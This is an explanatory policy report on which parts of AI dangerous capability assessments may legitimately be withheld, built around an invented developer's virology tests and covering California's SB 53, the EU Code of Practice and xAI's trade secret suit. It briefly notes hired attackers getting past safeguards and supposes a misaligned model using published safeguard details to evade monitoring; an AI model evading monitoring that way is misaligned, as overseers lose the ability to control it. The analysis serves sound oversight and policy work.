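# Which Parts of a Dangerous Capability Assessment Are Legitimately Secret

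## What a dangerous capability assessment contains and why parts of it are withheld

A dangerous capability assessment is the set of tests, and the reasoning based on them, that an AI developer or an outsider uses to judge whether a model could contribute to severe harm. These harms are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models escaping human control. Developers assess their most capable models before release, and many publish an account in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

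Publication is no longer purely voluntary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to publishing summarised reports where these help to assess or reduce serious risks. Both texts allow companies to remove material before publishing. People disagree about how much they may remove, and the dispute is easier to follow one part at a time, because a good reason for withholding one part of an assessment may not justify withholding another.

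### An invented assessment of help with virology

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has trained a new model and wants to know how much it could help someone working with dangerous viruses. Larkfield and all its numbers are invented, but its testing broadly follows the reporting checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the checklist in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

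Larkfield first describes the harm it fears. A person with some knowledge of biology but no laboratory experience might use the model to get past the failures that normally stop an amateur from growing a virus. A reader who knows this can ask whether the tests are relevant to that harm. A quiz on textbook facts would not be, because the amateur lacks laboratory experience rather than textbook facts.

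The test has 120 questions. Each describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the model must work out why. Virologists wrote the questions and the marking scheme. An outside virologist who read the questions could see whether they are difficult and resemble real problems at the bench, but she can judge much less from their number and format alone. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of questions, their format, the marking method and one sample question with a response. They also give an example of why the details matter. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders who know the public version can follow such a change only if the developer documents it.

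The next part is elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. Larkfield first asks the model each question once. It then tests a version without safeguards and adds a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. This scaffold provides a literature search and ten tries per question. Readers can use a description of this work to tell whether a low score would indicate a weak model or a weak test. System cards often leave that unclear, according to McCaslin and colleagues.

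Larkfield ends up with four scores:

| Who answered, and how | Share of questions correct |
| --- | --- |
| Model, one try, no scaffold | 41% |
| Model with scaffold, safeguards off | 68% |
| Virologists with internet access (median) | 52% |
| Model with scaffold, safeguards on | 9% |

All four are true, but a system card with only the 9% in it would still mislead readers, because that figure holds only while nobody bypasses the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues list reporting results only from models with safeguards applied as a known fault of published evaluations.

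A score should also be reported with the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are required. Larkfield had committed in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that beat the median virologist. A score of 41% is below that threshold and 68% is well above it, so whether the stronger safeguards are required depends on the elicitation. A reader who sees the scores without the threshold cannot tell whether Larkfield kept its commitment.

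The safeguards are a classifier (a smaller model that reads requests and blocks the dangerous ones), identity checks on some accounts, and staff who review suspicious conversations. From this list, a reader learns what is meant to stop an amateur from misusing the 68% model. To test the safeguards, Larkfield pays twenty outsiders to attack them for three weeks. They find two methods that get most of the questions answered. Larkfield fixes the weakness behind one and only partly blocks the other. How the test was run matters to the reader as much as the result. Bengio and colleagues note that an attacking team's make-up, number of rounds and tools can all change what it finds, and that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

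Finally, a committee decides to release the model with its safeguards on. One member objects that the half-blocked attack should have delayed the launch. This part of the assessment shows a reader how Larkfield got from evidence to decision, and that an informed person disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report this sort of disagreement and how long staff had to interpret the results before launch. Outsiders have little else to go on, because, as Bengio and colleagues write, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

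### What outsiders cannot find out for themselves

Only Larkfield's staff know any of this on the day the committee meets. Bengio and colleagues call this problem information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this private, so policymakers sometimes lack evidence that would help them decide well.

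Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with their own work either. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, so independent scientists can't build a copy to study. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A researcher with an ordinary Larkfield account could observe the 9% figure but would have no way to measure the 68%.

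Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act on thin evidence, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for better evidence, they leave people exposed. Companies that keep test results private make the evidence thinner than it has to be, which is a reason for disclosure. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies also have legitimate reasons for withholding information. For training data, they name intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but add that withholding can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material.

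The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and it describes the usefulness of the new transparency rules as uncertain because they are so recent. It supports the conclusion that somebody outside the company should know what the company's tests found, but it does not settle who that should be.

### Three grounds for secrecy

The most familiar ground for withholding part of an assessment is that it contains a trade secret. Under California's statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, information is a trade secret if it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is not generally known to the public or to those who could profit from it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The state's jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 4402. “Trade Secret” Defined* (2007), divides this test into three elements by listing secrecy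 separately from value and reasonable efforts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), or Trade Secrets Directive, also sets a three-part test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Larkfield's scaffold probably passes both tests if it took work to build, rivals would like to have it, and Larkfield restricts access to the code. The mere fact that Larkfield used a literature search probably passes neither, since any competent tester would think of using one.

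Trade secret law protects a company against theft and breach of confidence. In the EU, it does not give the company a right to refuse disclosure that another law requires. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves in force any rule that requires companies to reveal trade secrets, to authorities or to the public, for reasons of public interest. Lawmakers may choose to let AI developers cut trade secrets from a published report, but the Directive does not require them to.

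An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads to people who could do harm with it. For example, one of Larkfield's test questions about why a virus culture failed, printed with the correct answer, would teach readers something about growing viruses. McCaslin and colleagues use the term "information/attention hazards", where "attention" refers to the danger of alerting malicious people to something they might have overlooked, such as the one laboratory step at which a model is unusually helpful. This reason for secrecy doesn't depend on who owns the information. Larkfield would lose only money if it gave away its scaffold, but a dangerous protocol would harm strangers, whoever published it.

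Details about safeguards are similar to information hazards, and some are information hazards themselves. If Larkfield published the wording of the half-blocked attack, the exact topics its classifier blocks, or the score at which the classifier acts, readers could use that information immediately. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model with goals its developer did not intend might itself use published details to evade monitoring. Unlike the way a virus grows, safeguards can be changed, so a detail about last year's classifier may be useless to an attacker now.

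### Embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits

Companies also have other reasons to withhold information. Larkfield doesn't want to tell customers that hired testers beat its safeguards twice, and its lawyers don't want a future plaintiff to have the minutes in which a committee member objected. Neither reason justifies a redaction under SB 53 or the Code. SB 53 allows only redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The Code allows redactions that protect the effectiveness of safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

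The omission makes sense because lawmakers impose a duty to publish knowing that some results will be bad, and an exception for embarrassment would excuse the company in those cases. An exception for liability would be worse, since it would keep evidence from the people a model had harmed. Bengio and colleagues already list the lack of public information about risk management as one reason such harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice.

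Developers still have a self-interested motive to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that companies use internally, acknowledge that a developer may fear public or regulatory scrutiny if it admits to giving a model great autonomy. They think a high-level summary can reduce the harm to the developer's reputation, but a regulator may still dislike what it reads. They argue that a developer gains by finding such problems early, which is true if it can afford to wait but less clearly so if it is about to launch a model. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of concealment from other industries. Merck obscured troubling data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests.

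The better reading of the Directive and the California statute is that a bad result does not become a trade secret merely because customers would dislike it, though neither settles the point explicitly. The Directive's preamble gives some basis for arguing otherwise, because it counts harm to a company's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. But it also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and the Directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the general public interest.

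Cases are harder when a developer has both a self-serving motive and a legitimate reason to withhold the same information. The attack that Larkfield only partly blocked is embarrassing, and its details would also help an attacker. The embarrassment doesn't invalidate the security claim, but it is a reason to look closely at how much Larkfield removed. Larkfield can withhold the wording of the attack but should disclose that one attack still partly works. In California, a developer that also withheld that fact might violate a separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

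### Four kinds of reader

A company can show a passage to some readers and withhold it from others, though people often argue about secrecy as if the passage must be either published or hidden from everyone.

The public is the widest audience and includes rivals and attackers, whom no publisher can screen out. External evaluators test a model or review the assessment, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators can receive material that never becomes public. Signatories of the Code must give the EU's AI Office, on request, detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. If the developer shares material with no one, nobody else can check it.

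Trade secret law protects a secret by limiting who can read it. Under California's Civil Code section 3426.5, as published by Public.Law, a court must preserve an alleged secret during a lawsuit by means such as closed hearings and sealed records, but the judge still reads it. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the developer leaves the sensitive detail out of its public report, gives it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that party. Charnock and colleagues cite a case where restricted access helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards, as well as providing reassurance. The companies gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to make the improvements.

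So even if Larkfield is right that it must hide its attack wording from the public, that doesn't justify hiding it from a government tester. Confidential review also doesn't replace publication, as transparency advocates stress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. A few confidential reviewers can miss problems that a larger group would catch, and the public cannot easily tell whether their review was thorough or lenient.

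### Five questions to ask of any item

The following five questions are this report's own device. They come from no statute, though several have a parallel in the law.

1. **What harm could a reader do with it?** The answer should name a reader and an act. An amateur could learn a step from one of Larkfield's questions and its answer. Nobody can do anything with the fact that there are 120 of them.

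2. **Is it already known?** Information that is common knowledge in its field cannot be a trade secret under the Directive, and the California Legislature left out of "catastrophic risk" anything a model outputs that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. Some care is needed here, because a collection can be secret, or dangerous, when each piece of it is public. The Directive allows for this by protecting the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components.

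3. **What can no longer be checked if it is removed?** If Larkfield withholds 119 of its questions and prints one, readers lose some of their grip on the test's quality. If it withholds all description of the elicitation, they can no longer interpret any of the model's scores, including the ones it did publish.

4. **Would a summary, a range, a delay or a confidential copy do?** Larkfield could report "between 60% and 70%, above the median virologist" and give the exact figure to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues suggest a delay for facts that would reveal a company's plans, such as which family an internal model belongs to: auditors and regulators learn at once, and the public a little later.

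5. **When does the reason expire?** A court in California must as a rule end an injunction, if someone applies, once the trade secret has ceased to exist, according to the 2005 text of the statute at Justia. A launch plan stops being secret at the launch, and the wording of an attack loses most of its danger when the developer has repaired the hole, provided no other model shares it. For the virology answers there may be no such date.

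## California's SB 53 and the dispute over redactions

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess them before release, add safeguards and hire outside auditors. Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the group's recommendations.

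SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It does not set a level of safety that models must reach. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's RAISE Act is a similar law. Because SB 53 works mainly by making developers publish information, much of the argument over it in the summer of 2025 was about how much they would have to publish.

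### What the bill asked for in July 2025

The July 8 version of the bill required far more detail than the law does now. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, lists that version's requirements. A large developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks, what it did to reduce them and how it knew whether those measures worked. With each new model, it would also have had to publish the results of its risk assessments, including any that outside firms carried out under contract.

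Developers would also have had to disclose how much access outsiders had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had put on their talking to the public or to officials. A developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why and admit any limitations in the assessments behind the decision. At the July hearing, the committee proposed also requiring developers to publish their capability thresholds, say when a model passed one, and, from 2030, hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own protocols.

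Under these rules, Larkfield, the invented developer, would probably have had to publish all four virology scores and the fact that hired attackers found two ways past the safeguards. If its release had posed a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, Larkfield would also have had to explain why it went ahead.

The July bill already required developers to describe what kind of material they had redacted and why, and to keep the unredacted original for five years. The enacted law keeps this clause almost word for word, including the permitted grounds for redaction. Over the summer, the industry instead won a reduction in what developers had to publish.

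### What the Legislature changed

A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on September 11, lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The table compares the July text with the law that Newsom signed on September 29.

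| Subject | Bill of July 8, 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General methods | A protocol "in specific detail" | A framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Assessments of a new model | Results of all risk assessments and tests of safeguards | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
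| Decision to release a risky model | Reasons, process and limitations of the evidence | No separate item |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the assessments | A statement of the degree | Nothing |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law | The same |

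The move from results to summaries also weakened the redaction clause, although legislators didn't change its wording. If Larkfield blacks out a line in a published document, it must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original. Leaving the same line out of a summary doesn't count as a redaction, so Larkfield owes readers no explanation and the clause doesn't require it to keep the omitted text.

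Suppose Larkfield wrote in its summary that the model, when given extra tools, did better than the company's expert baseline. A reader would learn that the model had passed the threshold, but not that it scored 68% or had ten tries per question, and would see no sign that Larkfield had withheld those numbers. The statute does not define "summary" in a way that would require Larkfield to disclose them. The ban on materially misleading statements limits what Larkfield can leave out, since a summary that gave only the 9% score with safeguards on could well breach it. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports.

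Legislators made a bigger change to the rules for models that developers use internally. The July bill would have required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, on a previously announced schedule stated in days. The law instead requires them to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

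The public still gets a general account of how a developer manages these risks, because that is one of the ten subjects in the published framework, but it gets none of the findings. The annual report that the office sends to the Legislature and the governor covers only safety incidents. The law is also vague about what the office should do with the confidential summaries on internal use. The office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but no provision requires it to review the summaries. The law also permits it to share incident reports with other agencies, but does not give the same permission for the summaries.

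The California Legislature had to justify this secrecy because the state constitution requires findings whenever a statute limits access to official records. It found that disclosing the material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers may also have commercial reasons for keeping the scores of unreleased models private, but the Legislature did not rely on those reasons or mention trade secrets.

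The removal of the duty to discuss reproducibility drew less notice. This duty would have required developers to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments of catastrophic risk and of their safeguards. It was still in the bill in late August, when an industry letter listed it among the requirements, but it is missing from the September text. The committee's September analysis mentions only "simplifying disclosure requirements".

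This deletion is the hardest to defend as protecting secrets. The bill did not require anyone to make an assessment reproducible. Larkfield could have complied by writing that outsiders cannot repeat its virology test because the questions are private and nobody outside Larkfield can use the model with its safeguards off. That sentence would not help an attacker or a rival, but it would show readers how much of the assessment rests on Larkfield's word. The most likely objection to the duty is that "degree" is a loose term and developers would have answered with boilerplate, which is a reason to draft the duty better.

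### The objections from industry

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote the letter that listed the reproducibility duty. BSA wrote on August 21, before the main cuts, and called the whole regime too prescriptive. On secrecy, it objected that a protocol with detailed information on risk assessments and safeguards "risks creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit".

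BSA's objection is plainly right for some details, such as the wording of the attack that Larkfield only half blocked, although how many details of real safeguards are like that is a separate question. But BSA did not mention that the bill let developers redact for public safety and cybersecurity, or say which of the listed items would still be dangerous after such redactions. Larkfield's threshold, for example, would not help someone trying to grow a virus. The objection works better against the phrase "in specific detail", which invited disputes about whether a cautious developer had said enough and was removed in September.

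BSA's other objection was to audits, which can require access to proprietary information, consumers' personal data or the AI system itself. BSA saw a risk in each. It also complained that the auditor would have to send the state a summary of the outcome, with no protection for the company's secrets. The July text may have had this gap, because its redaction clause covered protocols, transparency reports and reports on internal use, all of which developers publish themselves. A sentence extending the clause to auditors' summaries would have closed it. BSA preferred that companies assess themselves until auditing standards for AI mature.

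The Consumer Technology Association (2025), another trade group, also criticized the audits when it asked Newsom to veto the bill. It added that the "timing and scope" of transparency reports created competitive risks, but didn't describe any. The objection to timing looks weaker, because the report isn't due until the model is released, so a developer doesn't have to tell rivals about the launch in advance. Scope is a fairer worry, since a full account of how a developer got a high score could save a competitor some work.

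In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, made the most direct objection to the redaction clause in a joint letter about the already narrowed bill. They argued that making developers justify redactions was "less effective" than never requiring them to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information, or "other confidential or proprietary information". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the letter.

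This argument has some merit. A company cannot take back a secret it has published, and a lawyer checking a long document just before a launch will sometimes miss one. Justifying a redaction can also reveal sensitive information. If Larkfield wrote that it had removed a method for getting past its filter on questions about virus cultures, attackers would learn that such a method exists.

The law deals with the second problem by requiring a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The associations' own proposal has a worse fault, because it would let a developer decide privately that something was secret, leave it out and publish a document that looked complete. Their last category is also much wider than trade secrets, since a company can make almost anything confidential, including a bad test result, by declining to share it.

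The three associations also objected to disclosure to the state alone, calling quarterly filings on internal use unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. Without "ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the requirements could make people less safe. An office holding risk summaries from several leading developers would be an attractive target, and the law requires it to take "all necessary precautions" but sets no technical standard. However, the law requires only summaries. A developer that feared a leak could describe the risk and its overall severity without including the steps of an attack, and the state would still know more than it would without the filing.

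BSA objected to publication and audits, while the associations objected to having to justify redactions and to filing confidentially. They wrote separate letters about different versions of the bill, and no single group raised all of these objections. But if the legislature had accepted them all, nobody outside the company would have been able to read the sensitive parts of an assessment.

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also registered opposition, but the committee quoted neither, so there is less to examine in their positions. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. A company's membership in a trade group is weak evidence of what it thinks about any particular clause.

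### What the California Report supports

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet claimed that the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* "warns against this level of disclosure". As they quote it, the report says that general details about the risks of AI models "can be made public without undermining security", especially where other models or technologies have already shown the same risks. It adds that developers should disclose specific details of concrete vulnerabilities carefully, and should first tell those in the supply chain who can fix them.

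This is familiar practice in computer security, where someone who finds a vulnerability tells the people who can fix it, gives them time, and then tells the public. The passage is about what to publish and in what order. It contains no objection to giving a government office a confidential summary, and its advice to warn some people "prior to broader disclosure" rests on the assumption that a vulnerability may be shared with a limited audience first.

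The associations could fairly reply that the Office of Emergency Services cannot repair a flaw in a developer's model, so the passage gives no reason to send the office details of one. That would support keeping working exploits out of the quarterly summaries, but not an objection to the summaries themselves, because a statement about catastrophic risk from internal use can be as general as the information the passage treats as safe for the public.

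The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes two other passages that weigh against the associations' reading. In one, the working group calls oversight "critical" for internal testing and safety controls as well as for model outputs, and notes that policies on internal deployment are common for high-risk technologies. In the other, it compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The group concludes from that history that companies need to be transparent with policymakers and external experts about their "internal risk assessments and research findings".

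The tobacco comparison fits Larkfield's 68% because the cigarette companies also kept a damaging finding about harm that they were best placed to know. It fits test materials less well, because parts of a biology assessment might help someone hurt strangers, and nobody could have used the cancer research that way. AI companies have also been much more open than tobacco companies were, and several have published warnings about their own products. So the comparison makes a good case for disclosing conclusions and a weaker one for disclosing test materials. The group uses it to argue that policymakers and experts should have access, but under the law's confidential filing on internal use, experts outside the government see nothing.

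### Replies from the sponsors and Anthropic

The bill's sponsors, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, called its duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in their letter of August 7 (Encode AI, 2025). Large developers had promised to manage severe risks and publish how they did it, and the bill would hold them to those promises without prescribing any technical standard. The sponsors also cited the California Report's view that transparency about assessments before release is "vital". The report's reasons are that the assessments are early signs of how a model may affect society and that people may take them as assurances of safety.

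The sponsors did not discuss redactions or trade secrets, but their argument bears on both. A developer can hardly claim as a trade secret something that it and its competitors already publish, and it cannot easily call a kind of disclosure too dangerous when several companies have made it with no evident harm. But the argument covers only what developers already publish, so it cannot show that an unpublished detail, such as the design of Larkfield's scaffold, should be published too. The committee noted in September that the documents developers publish with their models "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make a model look safer than others merely because its developer wrote more.

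Anthropic, itself an AI developer, made the same point in its letter, which the committee also reprinted. It said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. It also argued that competition was a reason for the law. Without one, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas a common duty to disclose would keep the more open developers from being put at a disadvantage.

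If every large developer must publish comparable summaries, each reveals something to its rivals and learns something from them, which answers part of the industry's worry. The exchange is uneven if one company has much better methods than the rest, and a company that already publishes a lot has an obvious interest in making its rivals do the same. Anthropic's letter endorsed the September version of the bill, since it describes transparency reports that summarise assessments and a confidential filing on internal use. The letter is therefore not evidence that Anthropic would have accepted the July version.

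Both letters invoked "trust but verify", a phrase associated with the California Report. By September the bill had lost most of its means of verification. It did not require audits, a statement on reproducibility or an account of the limits on what evaluators could disclose. The July text would also have stopped developers from using contracts to prevent outside assessors from reporting dangers to the attorney general, but the enacted law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

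### When a redaction is "necessary"

A developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. The California Legislature did not define the word. A lenient court might accept any redaction that helps protect a trade secret or public safety. A stricter court would ask whether a smaller redaction would have protected the same interest just as well.

The stricter reading is better. The statute directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings refer to public trust, accountability and the need for "timely and accurate information". If a developer could remove a whole page to hide one sentence, the word "necessary" would barely limit redactions. On the stricter reading, if Larkfield can protect its scaffold by withholding the code and the prompts, it may not also remove the fact that the model had ten tries per question. And if giving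 a range such as 60% to 70% would be enough to protect what an exact score would reveal, Larkfield must publish the range.

A reader could notice an excessive redaction from the explanation that goes with it. If Larkfield wrote "confidential business information removed," it would name none of the permitted grounds and would not tell readers what kind of information was missing. It would do better to explain that it had removed the wording of one attack on its safeguards because the attack still partly works and publishing it would endanger the public. The ground for that redaction would be public safety rather than cybersecurity, because the cybersecurity ground protects only the developer's own cybersecurity, and getting virology advice out of a chatbot does not give an attacker access to Larkfield's computers.

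No one outside the company is required to compare the note with the unredacted original. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 makes developers keep the removed material for five years but gives no official a specific right to request it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation over a document that does not comply, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper. An employee might provide that reason, since the law protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report violations. SB 53 does not extend this protection to outside testers who saw the full text.

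### xAI's trade secret claim over training data

Courts have begun to test trade secret claims against a different California AI disclosure law, AB 2013, which does not concern dangerous capability assessments. The law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*, xAI also claimed that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap for reverse-engineering its models, much as BSA had warned of a roadmap for attackers.

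xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning. xAI had argued that the law takes its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, so it had to show that the information was a trade secret in the first place. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, that they were significantly larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. He objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals", in words that Bloomberg Law's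 *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes.

Federal courts in California require a company to identify its trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. The claim "our elicitation methods are a trade secret" would be too general, but a company in court could describe a particular combination of prompts and tools to the judge in a sealed filing. A developer redacting a report under SB 53 has no one in the judge's role, so it can make the general claim publicly without having to identify the secret precisely to anyone.

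xAI did better with its argument about compelled speech. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between AI products. That meant the state had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, which is a lighter burden than the one xAI wanted to impose. The record was too thin to settle whether the law goes too far. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, he wrote, in a passage quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

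xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting disclosure, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argued that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products under a relaxed standard, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compared the required summary to an ingredient label and noted that food, drug and car companies had also attacked disclosure rules as threats to trade secrets or market freedom. That history is a reason to ask for evidence when a company makes this claim, but it does not show that any particular claim is false.

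The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on November 18, 2026, and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

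A property claim against SB 53 would start from a weaker position than xAI's claim against AB 2013. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released before its enactment, which may help xAI. SB 53 requires reports for new or substantially modified models, so developers know the terms before they release one, although some may use testing methods they built before the law existed. More importantly, SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect a trade secret, so a developer would have to explain how the law had taken a secret that the developer was allowed to redact.

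The redaction clause would do less to answer a compelled-speech claim. Bernal treated the disclosures required by AB 2013 as commercial speech because they tell customers about a product they might use. A report on catastrophic risk is partly for customers, but it also serves people who will never use the model and could be harmed by someone who does. A developer could therefore argue, without showing that anything in the report was secret, that the report is not commercial speech and that the state must meet a stricter test.

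## The EU Code of Practice drafts and what was left for the public

California's legislators reduced what developers had to publish but did not change the redaction clause. In the EU, the experts who drafted the Code of Practice changed both and explained why in notes beside the text. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and companies that sign the Code commit to following it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

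Developers who sign the Code write a Framework describing how they manage these risks across their models. They also write Model Reports, each covering a particular model, including its test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Larkfield's four virology scores would go into its Model Report.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The drafters received 354 written comments on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Civil society groups joined the general working groups, but the Commission's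 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions additional workshops for them only as a plan for the last round.

### How the duty to publish narrowed

After the first draft appeared on November 14, 2024, developers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released on December 19, describes this complaint in a note and responds by letting developers redact sensitive commercial information. This suggests that the first draft had a narrower exception for such information or none.

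Under the December draft, signatories would still have published "at a minimum" their Frameworks and their Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards. They could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, for example by making a safeguard less effective, but could remove sensitive commercial information only if publishing would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

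Developers would therefore have had to weigh their own loss against the public's gain. Larkfield could have withheld its scaffold's code, which would be worth a lot to rivals but add little to the public's understanding of the danger. It would have struggled to withhold the 68% score, because that figure shows whether the model passed Larkfield's threshold. The drafters' note describes the exception as applying "where societal benefits are minimal". That is stricter than the rule itself, under which a large enough commercial loss could outweigh even a considerable public benefit.

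In March 2025, the European Commission's third draft changed the wording so that signatories would publish only where this was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The drafters acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, but said the new wording fitted the AI Act better.

If most developers already publish these documents, the complaint about burden is weak. The legal complaint is stronger because the drafters were explaining duties that the Act already imposes, and they based this commitment mainly on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They could therefore ask developers to publish in order to reduce risk, but could less easily ask them to do so because the public deserves to know.

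The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps the condition but narrows the rest of the rule, which is now Measure 10.2.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
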